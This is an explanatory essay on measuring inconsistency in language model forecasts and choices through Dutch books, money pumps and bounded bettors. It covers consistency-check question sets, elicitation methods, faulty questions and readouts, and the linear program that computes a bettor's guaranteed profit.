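# Measuring how much a bettor could profit from inconsistent language model forecasts and choices

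## Dutch books, money pumps and bettors with limits

Language models will give a probability for almost any event and choose between almost any two options. Each answer tends to look sensible on its own, but the answers may be inconsistent with one another. For example, a model can give two rival parties a 60% chance each of winning the same election, or prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Long before language models existed, philosophers and statisticians had a way to measure this kind of inconsistency. They calculated how much money an opponent could be certain of winning from someone who bet or traded on the answers. This method is useful because it doesn't require knowing the right answers.

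In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured how much a bettor could profit from inconsistent language model forecasts of stock returns. They note that nobody can trade against the forecasts, so the "profits" measure inconsistency and are not financial returns.

### Probabilities as prices

Suppose a ticket pays 1 dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Under the betting interpretation of probability, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s, someone who considers 60 cents a fair price, at which they would as soon sell the ticket as buy it, has a probability of 60% for the event. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, gives the general version, in which the probability is the price divided by the payout, so a fair price of 12 dollars for a ticket that pays 20 also means 60%. He thinks it reasonable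 to hold that ratio fixed only when the sums are neither very large nor trivial, since people get nervous about big bets. For a language model, the researcher stipulates that the model will both buy and sell a 1-dollar ticket at whatever probability it states.

Suppose the model gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election that only one of them can win. An opponent sells it a ticket on each party for 60 cents, and each ticket pays 1 dollar if its party wins. The model pays 1.20 dollars for the two tickets. If either party wins, it gets back 1 dollar and loses 20 cents. If a third party wins, it loses the full 1.20 dollars. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each at the model's own stated odds, that together lose the model money whatever happens.

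Suppose the model had instead given each party a 40% chance of winning. The opponent could try reversing the bets and buying both tickets from the model for 80 cents. This guarantees a profit only if one of the two parties is certain to win. If there is a serious third party in the race, the remaining 20% may be that party's chance of winning. Whoever does the measuring therefore has to know how the claims are related, as well as their probabilities, to tell whether the forecasts are inconsistent.

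Probabilities are coherent if at least one probability distribution over the possible outcomes agrees with all of them. By de Finetti's theorem, probabilities for a finite list of events are coherent exactly when no Dutch book exists against them. Coherence rules out a Dutch book because each bet priced at the stated probabilities has an expected profit of zero under the distribution that agrees with them. Any combination of these bets also has an expected profit of zero, so it can't make money in every possible outcome.

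The converse, that every incoherent list of prices admits a Dutch book, is harder to prove in general, but simple cases are easy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* covers them. If A and B are mutually exclusive and a ticket on "A or B" is priced lower than the sum of the separate tickets, the bettor sells the separate tickets, buys the joint one and keeps the difference. If the joint price is higher than the sum, the bettor does the reverse.

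The "exactly when" is useful for testing because, as Andrews points out in *Revealed Rationality* (2026), a model that passes such a check cannot fail any further test of the same standard on the same answers.

Philosophers have argued about whether being open to a Dutch book makes a person irrational. An incoherent person can refuse to bet or may never meet a clever bookmaker, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a bookmaker could reverse the bets and give that person a sure gain. These objections matter less for a measurement than for a theory of rationality, because the researcher isn't predicting that the model will lose money. The measurement only requires that the stated prices can't all be fair. For example, two tickets that together pay at most $1 are not worth $1.20 together.

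### A three-step money pump

Choices have their own version of the Dutch book. Transitivity is the condition that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells the first published example of what can happen without it, from 1955. A candidate holds an offer of a full professorship at 5,000 dollars a year (A). The dean also has contracts for an associate professorship at 5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at 6,000 (C). The candidate prefers C to A because it pays a lot more, but B to C and A to B, because each time the grander title costs only a little salary. The dean charges 20 dollars a swap:

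1. The candidate hands over A and 20 dollars, and gets C.
2. The candidate hands over C and 20 dollars, and gets B.
3. The candidate hands over B and 20 dollars, and gets A.

The candidate now has the original contract and 60 dollars less, and the dean can start again. This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the chooser but together return it to its starting position with less money. The fee must be small enough that every swap still looks worthwhile, but such a fee should exist if the preferences are real.

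A candidate who saw all this coming would do better. Knowing that step 3 would follow step 2, they would see that giving up C for B really means ending with A minus the fees, and would stop at C. *Money-Pump Arguments* has a reply, the "upfront" pump, which catches people who think ahead. The exploiter first offers to let the candidate keep A, for good, in return for a fee. Should the candidate refuse, the next offer is B for A, and should they refuse that too, the last offer is C for A. Reason backwards. At the last offer the candidate would take C. So at the middle offer the real choice is between B and C, and the candidate would take B. So at the first offer the real choice is between B and A-less-the-fee, and the candidate pays. Three refusals would have kept A for nothing. (Gustafsson uses pumps of this sort to defend most of expected utility theory, a much bigger claim and a contested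 one.)

Whether the chooser considers the offers together seems to matter more for language models. Rabinowicz argues that Dutch books and money pumps both work only on agents who decide on each offer separately. A competent agent who made a single decision about the whole package would turn it down. A model answering questions in separate sessions is about as disunified as a decision-maker can be, because no session has access to the others. Andrews and Sarkar query their models this way to mimic a product in which unrelated users ask unrelated questions.

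### Four limits on the bettor

The profit available to a bettor with no limits is a poor measure of inconsistency. With unlimited stakes, the bettor can make an infinite profit from the slightest inconsistency. With unlimited reasoning ability, it can guarantee a profit against anyone who is unsure of a provable theorem, and with inside information it can beat even a perfectly coherent forecaster. Researchers therefore use a bounded bettor, a hypothetical opponent with stated limits, and the meaning of the measured profit depends on the limits they choose.

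Measuring guaranteed profit requires a cap on the total stake, because a bettor who can repeat a winning trade forever has no maximum profit. A supplement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an agent who puts 51% on a claim and 51% on its negation, and so pays 1.02 dollars for a certain 1.00. Without a cap, a bettor could make as much from this agent as from the model that gave 60% to each of two parties. If the total face value of the tickets is capped at 1 dollar, half a ticket on each side earns the bettor 1 cent from the agent and 10 cents from the model. Guaranteed profit is the most a bettor can be sure of winning whatever the outcome, and is given below per unit staked unless stated otherwise.

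Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1999), in *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models*, use other denominators. They divide the sure gain by what one side or the other stakes, which measures degrees of incoherence where de Finetti's criterion gives only a yes or a no. In the election example, the model stakes 1.20 dollars and the bettor stakes the remaining 80 cents of the 2-dollar payout. The same 20 cents is a loss rate of one sixth for the model or a profit rate of one quarter for the bettor, so figures from two studies can be compared only if they use the same denominator. The cap also means that a model with one bad pair of answers gets the same score as a model with fifty equally bad, unrelated pairs, because a bettor with a fixed amount to stake puts it where the return is highest.

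Another limit is the number of claims the bettor may combine. Suppose a model gives a party a 30% chance of a landslide, a 30% chance of a narrow win, and a 50% chance of winning at all. Any two of these probabilities are consistent, so a bettor restricted to pairs would find nothing wrong, but the three together are inconsistent. A bettor who may combine three claims can sell the landslide and narrow-win tickets for a total of 60 cents, buy the plain win ticket for 50, and keep 10 cents, since the payouts cancel in every outcome.

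*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) uses this limit to build a scale of coherence. Pairs reveal a claim priced inconsistently with its negation or with the same claim in other words. Triples add conjunctions and simple chains of inference, and the scale continues with larger groups. Allowing more claims in a group never lowers the guaranteed profit, but it requires more computation. For a fixed group size, the work grows polynomially with the total number of claims. A hundred claims contain 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Checking full coherence is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method is known, and one exists only if P equals NP. The difficulty comes from the number of possible outcomes, which exceeds a billion for just thirty logically independent yes-or-no claims. Dragonevskiy concludes that any bounded agent, human or machine, can be coherent only up to some level.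 A researcher can still check a dozen related questions completely, which is all that most tests involve.

The bettor must know no more than the model, so that any profit comes from the model's inconsistency rather than its ignorance. Suppose the model gives the two parties coherent probabilities of 60% and 40%, but the bettor has already seen the vote count. The bettor can profit by buying the winning ticket, but this shows only that the model hadn't seen the count. For this reason, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz both insist that the exploiter have no private information. Researchers can apply this restriction with little extra work by crediting the bettor only with what the bets earn in the worst logically possible outcome. Knowing which outcome will happen then adds nothing to the bettor's measured profit, though the bettor can still use knowledge of how the claims are logically related.

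The bettor's computing power also needs a limit, because some logical relations are very hard to find. Consider the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. It can be either proved or disproved, so standard probability theory doesn't allow for doubt about it. If the claim is true, 1+1=2 implies it, and a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of it as of 1+1=2. A bettor who has computed the digit can therefore guarantee a profit against someone who gives the claim a 10% probability. Yet 10% is surely the sensible answer for anyone who hasn't computed it. Limiting the bettor's computation removes the penalty for not having done a long calculation, but keeps the penalty for missing patterns that take little computation to find.

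### Logical induction

The digit of pi example comes from *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which uses bettors with limited computing power to define reasonable belief about mathematics. *Logical Induction* describes a market that runs forever. Each day a reasoner posts a price for every mathematical sentence, and a share in a sentence is worth 1 dollar if the sentence is true. A slow process publishes theorems as it proves them. Traders are programs that read the price history and place orders, and they must produce their orders for day n in time polynomial in n.

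A reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits its prices. A trader exploits them if its possible losses never go below some fixed floor while its possible gains grow without limit. The definition values the trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false that the theorems published so far have not ruled out. Suppose the reasoner prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day and a trader buys one share daily. Until the proof appears, each purchase adds 50 cents to the trader's possible loss. After that, the trader gains 50 cents a day. A reasoner that never corrects the price is exploitable, but one that corrects it after a month has lost a finite sum and may still meet the criterion.

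This criterion is deliberately weaker than a ban on Dutch books, as it allows prices to be incoherent on any given day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable procedure can meet it regardless of the order in which theorems appear. Roughly, for any single trader there are prices at which it would not trade. Each day, the procedure combines a growing number of traders into one and sets prices at which the combined trader would not trade. This requires orders to vary smoothly with prices, because a trader that switches abruptly from buying to selling might leave no price at which it does neither.

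The prices become coherent in the limit, and they settle at about 10% for "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at large n, provided the digits are hard to predict. The paper describes the algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It also gives no way to grade a finite batch of answers, since it allows any finite loss. The studies of language models take the idea of a limited opponent from the paper and apply it to a few claims at a time. Dragonevskiy explicitly credits the paper, and Andrews cites it as the same principle in another setting.

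### Getting prices out of a model

Researchers have to ask a model for its probabilities and choices because it has no list of prices to look up. This procedure, called elicitation, includes deciding on the wording, the answer format, whether questions share a session, and how often to repeat each one. Andrews and Sarkar have the model state a number to four decimal places. Dragonevskiy instead measures how much probability the model puts on answering yes. Andrews suggests fixing a role, such as weather forecaster, for each batch of questions, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles ought to agree. Coherence in this sense is a property of the responses, and Andrews and Sarkar leave open whether they reflect anything that should be called belief.

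Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, coded 1 for events that happened and 0 for those that didn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. A forecast about the year 2040 can't be scored until then, when the model that made it will presumably be long out of use. Old questions are a poor substitute, since their outcomes may be in the model's training text. Andrews and Sarkar chose dates after the release of their main model partly to avoid that. Researchers can compute guaranteed profit as soon as they have the model's answers, because it depends only on those answers and the logical relations between them.

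The profit a bettor could make can't replace the Brier score, because it doesn't measure accuracy. In Andrews and Sarkar's example, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is perfectly coherent. *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* (2022) argues that probabilities open to a Dutch book always guide action worse than they need to, but that the degree of openness is not a good measure of how much worse.

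Because researchers can measure consistency without knowing outcomes, they can study whether and why models become more consistent over time. Coherence pressure is any influence in training or use that tends to make a model's probabilities or choices more consistent with one another. It can be deliberate, as when Dragonevskiy trains models against an artificial trader that looks for profitable bets and penalises them by the amount the trader wins. It could also arise unintentionally, for example if firms dropped trading models whose inconsistent quotes lost them money. In both cases the pressure acts only on consistency, and Andrews warns that a model could satisfy every axiom of rational choice and still have terrible beliefs and goals.

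## Building sets of related questions and asking the model

To look for a Dutch book, a researcher needs questions that are logically related in a known way. A consistency check is a group of such questions together with the condition that coherent answers must meet. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) introduced this approach for language model forecasts in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They wanted to evaluate models on tasks where people can't tell whether an answer is right, such as forecasting distant events. They reasoned that if people can verify how some questions are related, the true answers must be related in a corresponding way, and the model's answers should be too. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning a World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one forecast is wrong,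 although the check can't show which.

The forecasting test had 380 questions in 1,220 variants. Some asked about an event and its negation, some reworded a single question, and some tested whether conditional probabilities followed Bayes' rule. Others asked for one quantity at several dates. For example, one set asked for the men's 100-metre world record in 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. The record time can only fall or stay the same.

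Later researchers built larger sets of related questions. Some had a language model write new questions related to real forecasting questions, which keeps the test close to what people ask. Others generated every question from a fixed list of possible outcomes, so the logical relations between the questions are certain.

### Writing questions around real forecasts

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues automated most of the work in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). Each of their questions has a title, a body with the resolution criteria (the rules for deciding whether the answer is yes or no), and a date by which the answer will be known.

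The researchers scraped more than 500 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, of which 242 passed a quality check. They also had OpenAI's gpt-4o write questions from news articles published in July and August 2024. News articles mostly report things that happened, so the answer to most of these questions was yes. To get a more even mix of answers, gpt-4o swapped companies, places or subjects for similar ones, for example turning a question about a Tesla software upgrade in China into one about Ford in the United States. This expanded 221 questions to 4,763, and the researchers kept 2,621 whose answers a model with internet access could find. They also had gpt-4o invent questions about events up to 2028, and kept 900. They could use these questions without knowing the answers, because they needed answers only to compare consistency with accuracy.

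The researchers next combined these base questions into groups. A negation or a paraphrase needs only one base question, but most checks need two or three, and random combinations produce strange questions, such as whether SpaceX will be worth $200 billion by 2030, given that Sri Lanka's rice production grows 40% by 2040. The researchers therefore took 2,000 combinations, had a language model score from 0 to 10 how sensible it was to consider the questions together, and kept the 200 best for each check. Under the scoring instructions, a Trump victory is a sensible match for US economic growth, which it might affect, but not for the men's deadlift record.

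gpt-4o then wrote the related questions in full. A combined question needs resolution criteria that keep every detail of the originals, and "and" and "or" are ambiguous in English. "Will P happen or will Q happen?" sounds like a request to pick one, so the instructions recommend "Will either of the following occur: (a) P (b) Q?" The researchers could have listed the original questions side by side and stated the logical operation. They decided against it because models might respond differently to such an unnatural format.

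A further call to gpt-4o checked each group and rejected any whose questions were not logically related as intended. One example in its instructions pairs the question of whether at least half of the world's population will live in Asia by 2050 with the question of whether Asia will have at least 3 billion residents. A yes to the first guarantees a yes to the second only if the world population is at least 6 billion.

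Paleka and colleagues put each question to the model in a separate query. For each of ten checks, most models answered 500 groups of questions, 200 from the forecasting sites and 300 from the news. The 2028 questions supplied another 300 groups per check.

The table lists the ten checks. A, B and C stand for events, and P(A) is the probability the model gives to A. A ticket on "B given A" pays out if both happen, loses if A happens without B, and is refunded if A doesn't happen.

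| Check | Questions | Condition on the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | A; not A | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | A; B, the same event in other words | P(A) = P(B) |
| Consequence | A; B, which follows from A | P(A) ≤ P(B) |
| AndOr | A; B; A and B; A or B | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) |
| And | A; B; A and B | max(P(A) + P(B) − 1, 0) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)) |
| Or | A; B; A or B | max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B)) |
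| But | A; B but not A; A or B | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) |
| Cond | A; B given A; A and B | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |
| CondCond | A; B given A; C given A and B; all three | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) |
| ExpEvidence | A; B; A given B; A given not B | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × (1 − P(B)) |

The earlier example of the landslide and the narrow win violates But. ExpEvidence is less obvious. Suppose a model gives the Democrats a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives, and gives the space industry a 20% chance of reaching 1 trillion dollars in revenue if they win and a 10% chance if they don't. ExpEvidence then requires its overall probability of the industry reaching 1 trillion dollars to be 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 10%, or 16%.

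A model can pass many of these checks without being consistent or informative. A model that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten, failing only But, Cond and CondCond. A model can also pass And and Or separately but fail AndOr. For example, if it gives A and B 50% each, "A and B" 40% and "A or B" 90%, both combined probabilities are within their permitted ranges. But it fails AndOr because the probabilities of the two single events add up to 100%, while those of the two combinations add up to 130%.

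### Generating questions from a list of outcomes

Andrews and Sarkar avoid verifying the logic by starting from the possible outcomes. They take a stock's return on a future day and divide it by the standard deviation of its returns over the previous 60 trading days. The result falls into one of four bins: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, or 1 and above. Each question asks for the probability that the return will fall in a given set of bins. Four bins have 16 subsets. Excluding the empty set, which is impossible, and the full set, which is certain, leaves 14 events: four single bins, six pairs and four sets of three. They write the questions from a template, so the negation of "falls in" the lowest bin is "does not fall in" it.

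These 14 answers are coherent only if they all fit one set of four bin probabilities that add up to 100%. A model that answered 50% to every question would be incoherent, because its four bin probabilities would add up to 200%.

The researchers then extend the panel to two, three and four days by asking the 14 questions about each day and adding questions that connect the days. For each pair of days, they divide the bins into two groups in six ways: up against down, the two extreme bins against the middle two, and each single bin against the rest. Each division gives four combinations across the two days, such as up then down, so a pair of days adds 24 questions. The probabilities of "up then up" and "up then down" must add up to the probability of "up" on the first day. They also ask about every pattern of ups and downs over three or four days. The panel has 14 questions for one day, 52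 for two, 122 for three and 248 for four, while the number of possible outcomes grows from 4 to 256.

A separate panel covers two stocks on the same day, with 14 questions about each stock and one about each of the 16 combinations of one stock's bin with the other's. These larger panels have more questions and tighter logical constraints, and either could affect the guaranteed profit. To separate these effects, Andrews and Sarkar also compare sets of eight questions. Every set has the four single bins of one stock and four combinations with the other stock's bins. In a "linked" set, the four combinations all involve the same bin of the first stock, so their probabilities must add up to that bin's probability. In a "dispersed" set, each combination involves a different bin of the first stock, so no such sum applies.

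Outcome lists can also come from outside finance. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) uses 160 short texts, each with three possible labels, such as whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each label, it asks the model whether the label applies, whether it doesn't apply and whether one of the other two does. A final multiple-choice question brings the total to ten per text. Every question repeats a paragraph that defines the labels and states that exactly one applies. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (Imel and Qi, 2026) builds 24 miniature worlds with only two possible outcomes, such as a token that is either red or blue, and uses a program to confirm that exactly one description in each pair is true. Dragonevskiy fills templates with both real facts, such as capital cities, and fictional entities, which the model can't know anything about.

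Generated questions make it much easier to trust that a violation is real, but they cover a narrow range of subjects. Andrews and Sarkar acknowledge that forecasts of scaled stock returns are not direct evidence about forecasts on other subjects. A finding that appears with both approaches is much more convincing than one that appears with only one.

### Asking the model

**Separate sessions or one query.** Paleka and colleagues ask one question at a time, as do Andrews and Sarkar in their main test. A model that sees an event and its negation together can subtract one probability from 100% to get the other, so its answers are a poor guide to what it would tell two users who asked separately. Asking all the questions together tests whether the model can apply the logic when it sees them all. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 one-day questions in one query, the inconsistency in their main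 model nearly disappeared. Li and colleagues also sent their ten questions together, in shuffled order and under meaningless labels, so that the labels wouldn't reveal the logic.

Imel and Qi point out that each session is a separate context, and the probability axioms alone don't require answers from different contexts to agree. They treat agreement as a practical requirement for anyone who wants to interpret the answers as estimates that don't depend on wording. That seems right for forecasts, since users who ask about the same event expect the same answer.

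A researcher can get a probability from a language model by asking it to state a number or by calculating one from its token probabilities. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. For a yes-or-no question, the researcher can divide the probability that the first token is "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If "yes" has 60%, "no" has 20% and other tokens share the remaining 20%, the result is 75%.

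Token probabilities give an exact figure from a single run and avoid the round numbers that models tend to state. But the first token may not match the answer the model would write, and models can favour one answer label regardless of the question. Li and colleagues used both methods on the same model and found much larger inconsistencies in the token probabilities, so a measurement of incoherence means little unless researchers report how they obtained the answers.

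Any model can be asked to state a number, and it can reason before answering. Paleka and colleagues let some models reason in free-form text and then use a second model to extract the number, because requiring a strict format might make the reasoning worse. There is also some evidence that stated numbers are informative. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compares a single stated probability with a belief inferred from many of a model's responses. For the best models, the stated probability accounts for over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive performance, but for weak models it is a much poorer summary.

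A third possibility, the probability a model assigns to a whole sentence, is unsuitable here. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) lists as its main problems that it depends on the sentence's wording, its length, and how it is split into tokens. A negation usually has more words than the original sentence, so the two probabilities would differ for reasons unrelated to the event.

Rounding alone can create a guaranteed profit, so the number of decimal places also matters. Andrews and Sarkar request four, which limits this profit to 0.00005 per unit staked. Asking for whole percentages would have raised the limit to 0.005, more than twice the average profit they found against their main model.

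Andrews and Sarkar begin every query by telling the model that it is a probabilistic forecaster, following Andrews's advice to keep to one role.

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Andrews and Sarkar ask their main model everything five times, calculate the profit separately for each round and average the results. They also try averaging the answers before calculating the profit. Imel and Qi explain why the order matters. Suppose a model answers either 20% or 80%, at random, both to a question and to its negation. The average answers are 50% and 50%, which are consistent because they add up to 100%, but the sums of individual pairs miss 100% by 30 percentage points on average. Averaging first can never make the inconsistency larger. It suits researchers studying systematic bias, whereas calculating the profit separately is closer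 to the experience of users, who see only one answer.

Repeating questions also helps estimate how much inconsistency to expect from randomness alone. Li and colleagues asked Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities directly, every question twice. For each event and its negation, they added the two probabilities in each round, then divided the difference between the rounds' sums by √2, because the difference between two noisy sums varies √2 times as much as either sum. If the sums were 1.05 and 1.02, the result would be about 0.02. The average over all pairs is an estimate of how far from 1 the sum would be for a coherent model with the same randomness. Fluri and colleagues used a simpler method, asking an identical question four times and comparing the spread of the answers with the spread across four different wordings.

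### Faulty questions

A faulty question can make a coherent model look inconsistent. The most common risk is a "negation" that isn't the exact opposite of the original question. For example, the appendix of Paleka and colleagues' paper includes a sample Metaculus question whose title asks whether SpaceX will land people on Mars before 2030, but whose resolution criteria accept a landing up to December 31, 2030. If someone wrote the negation from the title, a landing in June 2030 would make the answer to both questions yes. A coherent model could then give them probabilities that add up to more than 100%.

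Paleka and colleagues have gpt-4o look for mismatches between a question's title and its criteria, and between the criteria of a question and its supposed negation. However, gpt-4o also writes the questions and is one of the models they test, so it may miss its own mistakes. People should still read a sample, starting with the groups that show the largest violations, since those are likely to include faulty questions. Researchers can also repeat the test on questions whose logical relationships are certain. Imel and Qi did this because some of their negations of real fact-checking claims differed from the originals in tense or modality (words such as "may" and "must"). The inconsistency also appeared in their two-outcome worlds, so faulty negations can't fully explain it.

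The phrasing of a negated question can mislead a model even when the negation is correct. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) warns that phrasings such as "Is it not correct that...?" can encourage a model to agree with the questioner, and uses the more neutral "Is it true that" and "Is it false that" instead. Li and colleagues ask "Is it true that the label is not X?" for a similar reason. They also worry about double negatives, such as "not contradiction", and repeat their comparison without the labels that cause them. A further test is to ask whether one of the other two labels applies, which describes the same event without the word "not". If a model's answers are consistent in that form but not in the negated one, the wording is causing the inconsistency.

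Paraphrases can also change the event. Fluri and colleagues, for example, reword "by 2035" as "before 2035" in a question about whether Cavendish bananas' share of exports will fall below 50%. Some readers would include 2035 in the first version but not in the second. One extra year could justify a small difference in probability but hardly one of 30 points, so the size of the gap helps to distinguish an imprecise paraphrase from an inconsistent model. Fluri and colleagues removed invalid paraphrases by hand but accept they may have missed some. Vague criteria cause the same problem. The verification instructions of Paleka and colleagues give an example in which one question defines an epidemic as more than 15 infections per 100,000 people over two weeks and another defines it as "a large number of people". gpt-4o has to reject the pair because nobody can tell how the two definitions are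 related.

Odd combinations cause a different problem. The SpaceX and rice question is logically sound, so inconsistent answers to it still count as violations, but they may show only that the model handles bizarre questions badly. Relevance scores reduce this risk but don't remove it, because keeping the best 200 of 2,000 combinations sets no minimum standard. For example, one sample group from the 2028 set combines the space industry's revenue with control of the House. Researchers can check whether violations are concentrated in the low-scoring groups.

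### Faulty readouts

Sometimes the questions are fine and the researcher misreads the answers. Dragonevskiy measured token probabilities in three formats: yes or no in Russian, true or false in English, and a numbered choice in Russian. He excluded any group of questions for which the expected answer tokens held less than half of the total probability. This filter is meant to remove cases where the model was about to write something else. It missed all three of the failures he later discovered:

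- One answer option was a Cyrillic letter that collided with the first token of the Russian word for "true". The readout confused the two and recorded answers the wrong way round, and he had to discard the whole first run.
- One model's chat template, the hidden formatting around each message, was in a reasoning mode that used up the first answer token, so the readout was looking in the wrong place.
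- Answers in the numbered-choice format had almost no correlation with the other two in some cases (between about 0.02 and 0.4), and they flipped when he added an irrelevant introduction.

The filter fails in the first case because it measures whether the model uses the expected tokens, which it did. A negation check would not have helped either. If a model gives an event 70% and its negation 30%, reversing both answers gives 30% and 70%, which still add up to 100%. Dragonevskiy found the faults by comparing the price of the same claim in different formats, where a reversed answer shows up as a gap between 70% and 30%. Asking a few questions with obvious answers, such as whether Paris is the capital of France, would be an even easier way to test for reversals.

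Researchers should also report how many answers they discard. Li and colleagues record the total probability on the answer tokens for every question, so readers can see which readouts are based on very little probability. When the model states its probabilities as numbers, Andrews and Sarkar accept a response only if it has exactly the requested fields and probabilities between 0 and 1, and otherwise ask again. Only about 1% of requests to their main model needed a retry, mostly because of rate limits and provider or response errors. Dragonevskiy's filter, by contrast, removed 27% of the question groups for one model, and that model's answers to the remaining 73% may not be typical.

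## Computing the profit a bettor could guarantee

Once the answers are collected, the researcher finds the bets with the largest worst-case profit. This takes one line of arithmetic for two answers, but Andrews and Sarkar's one-day stock panel has 14, and the bettor may buy or sell any amount of each ticket. Andrews and Sarkar find the best bets with a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the goal and the limits are all weighted sums of the unknowns. Paleka and colleagues use a different measure, in which prices move as the bettor trades. The two measures can rank the same two forecasts differently by inconsistency.

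### The linear program

The linear program uses these quantities:

- E₁, …, Eₙ are the events in the questions, and pᵢ is the model's probability for Eᵢ.
- ω₁, …, ωₘ are the possible outcomes, in just enough detail to settle every question. The one-day stock panel has four, one for each bin.
- Mᵢⱼ is 1 if Eᵢ happens in outcome ωⱼ, and 0 if it doesn't.
- bᵢ is the bettor's stake on Eᵢ, meaning the number of 1-dollar tickets the bettor buys from the model at price pᵢ. A negative stake means that the bettor sells tickets to the model.

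A ticket bought at pᵢ earns 1 − pᵢ if the event happens and loses pᵢ if it doesn't. Both cases equal Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ, so the bettor's total profit in outcome ωⱼ is the sum of bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) over all the events. The guaranteed profit L is the best worst case:

L = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], subject to Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

To make this problem linear, the researcher adds a variable t and maximises it, requiring the profit to be at least t in every outcome. The researcher also removes the absolute values by splitting each stake into a nonnegative amount bought and a nonnegative amount sold. L is never negative, because the bettor can always stake nothing.

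The cap of 1 applies to the face value of the tickets. The buyer of a ticket risks pᵢ and the seller risks the other 1 − pᵢ, so the cap also limits the total that the two sides risk.

Andrews and Sarkar illustrate the calculation with an unusually inconsistent set of answers. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the scaled return would fall between −1 and 0, 0.3833 that it would fall between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would fall between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, so their probabilities should add up to 0.8167, but they add up to 0.7833. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range, for $0.2611 in total, and sells a third of a ticket on the wide range for $0.2722. If the return falls between −1 and 1, the bettor collects a third of a dollar and pays out the same amount. Otherwise no ticket pays. The bettor keeps $0.0111 either way and doesn't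 need the other 11 answers in the panel.

### The nearest coherent forecast

The guaranteed profit is also a distance. Suppose a researcher wants to adjust the answers until they are coherent, while keeping the largest single adjustment as small as possible. The size of that largest adjustment is exactly L. The proof has three steps:

1. Take any probability distribution π over the outcomes, and let qᵢ be the probability it gives to Eᵢ. The q's are then a coherent forecast. Under π, the bettor's expected profit is Σᵢ bᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ). This average can't be lower than the profit in the worst outcome, and it equals that profit if π puts all its weight on the worst outcome. The lowest profit over all outcomes is therefore the same as the lowest expected profit over all distributions, so L = max over b of [ min over π of Σᵢ bᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ) ].
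2. For fixed stakes the sum is linear in π, and for a fixed π it is linear in the stakes. The permitted stakes and the distributions both form closed, bounded, convex sets. Under these conditions the minimax theorem lets the maximum and minimum swap places, so the bettor gains nothing by choosing the stakes after seeing π.
3. A bettor who has seen π does best to put the whole stake on the event with the largest gap between qᵢ and pᵢ, buying if the model's price is too low and selling if it is too high. This earns the size of that gap.

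L is therefore the smallest possible value, over all coherent forecasts q, of the largest |qᵢ − pᵢ|. In the stock example, raising the two narrow-range probabilities by about 0.0111 each and lowering the wide-range probability by the same amount closes the gap of 0.0334. Smaller adjustments wouldn't close it, because the gap depends on only these three probabilities.

By the same reasoning, the profit for any check that is a simple sum is the gap divided by the number of answers in the sum, or slightly more if an answer is so close to 0 or 1 that it can't move far enough. A gap of 10 percentage points gives a profit of 0.05 in the Negation check (two answers), 0.033 in But (three), and 0.025 in AndOr (four). This affects comparisons of average profits across checks, because the same gap gives a smaller profit when a check has more answers.

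### Earlier measures

Statisticians measured incoherence by the size of a sure loss well before language models existed. *Two Measures of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1998) introduced the rates of loss and profit described earlier. In their later paper, Schervish and colleagues note that one of these two rates is a special case of a more flexible framework that Robert Nau published in 1989.

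The choice of denominator can change the ranking of two forecasts as well as the size of the numbers. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 60%, 70% and 20% to three outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. In the linear program, the bettor sells the model a third of a ticket on each outcome and earns 0.167. Schervish and colleagues' rate of profit divides by the bettor's own money instead. Selling the 20% ticket would require the bettor to put up 80 cents to receive 20, so the bettor gets a higher rate by selling only the other two. Those bring in 1.30 dollars against a payout of at most 1 dollar, a gain of 30 cents on 70 cents of the bettor's own money, or 43%. If the model had given 50% to each outcome, the best rate would be only 33%, but the linear program would still give 0.167.

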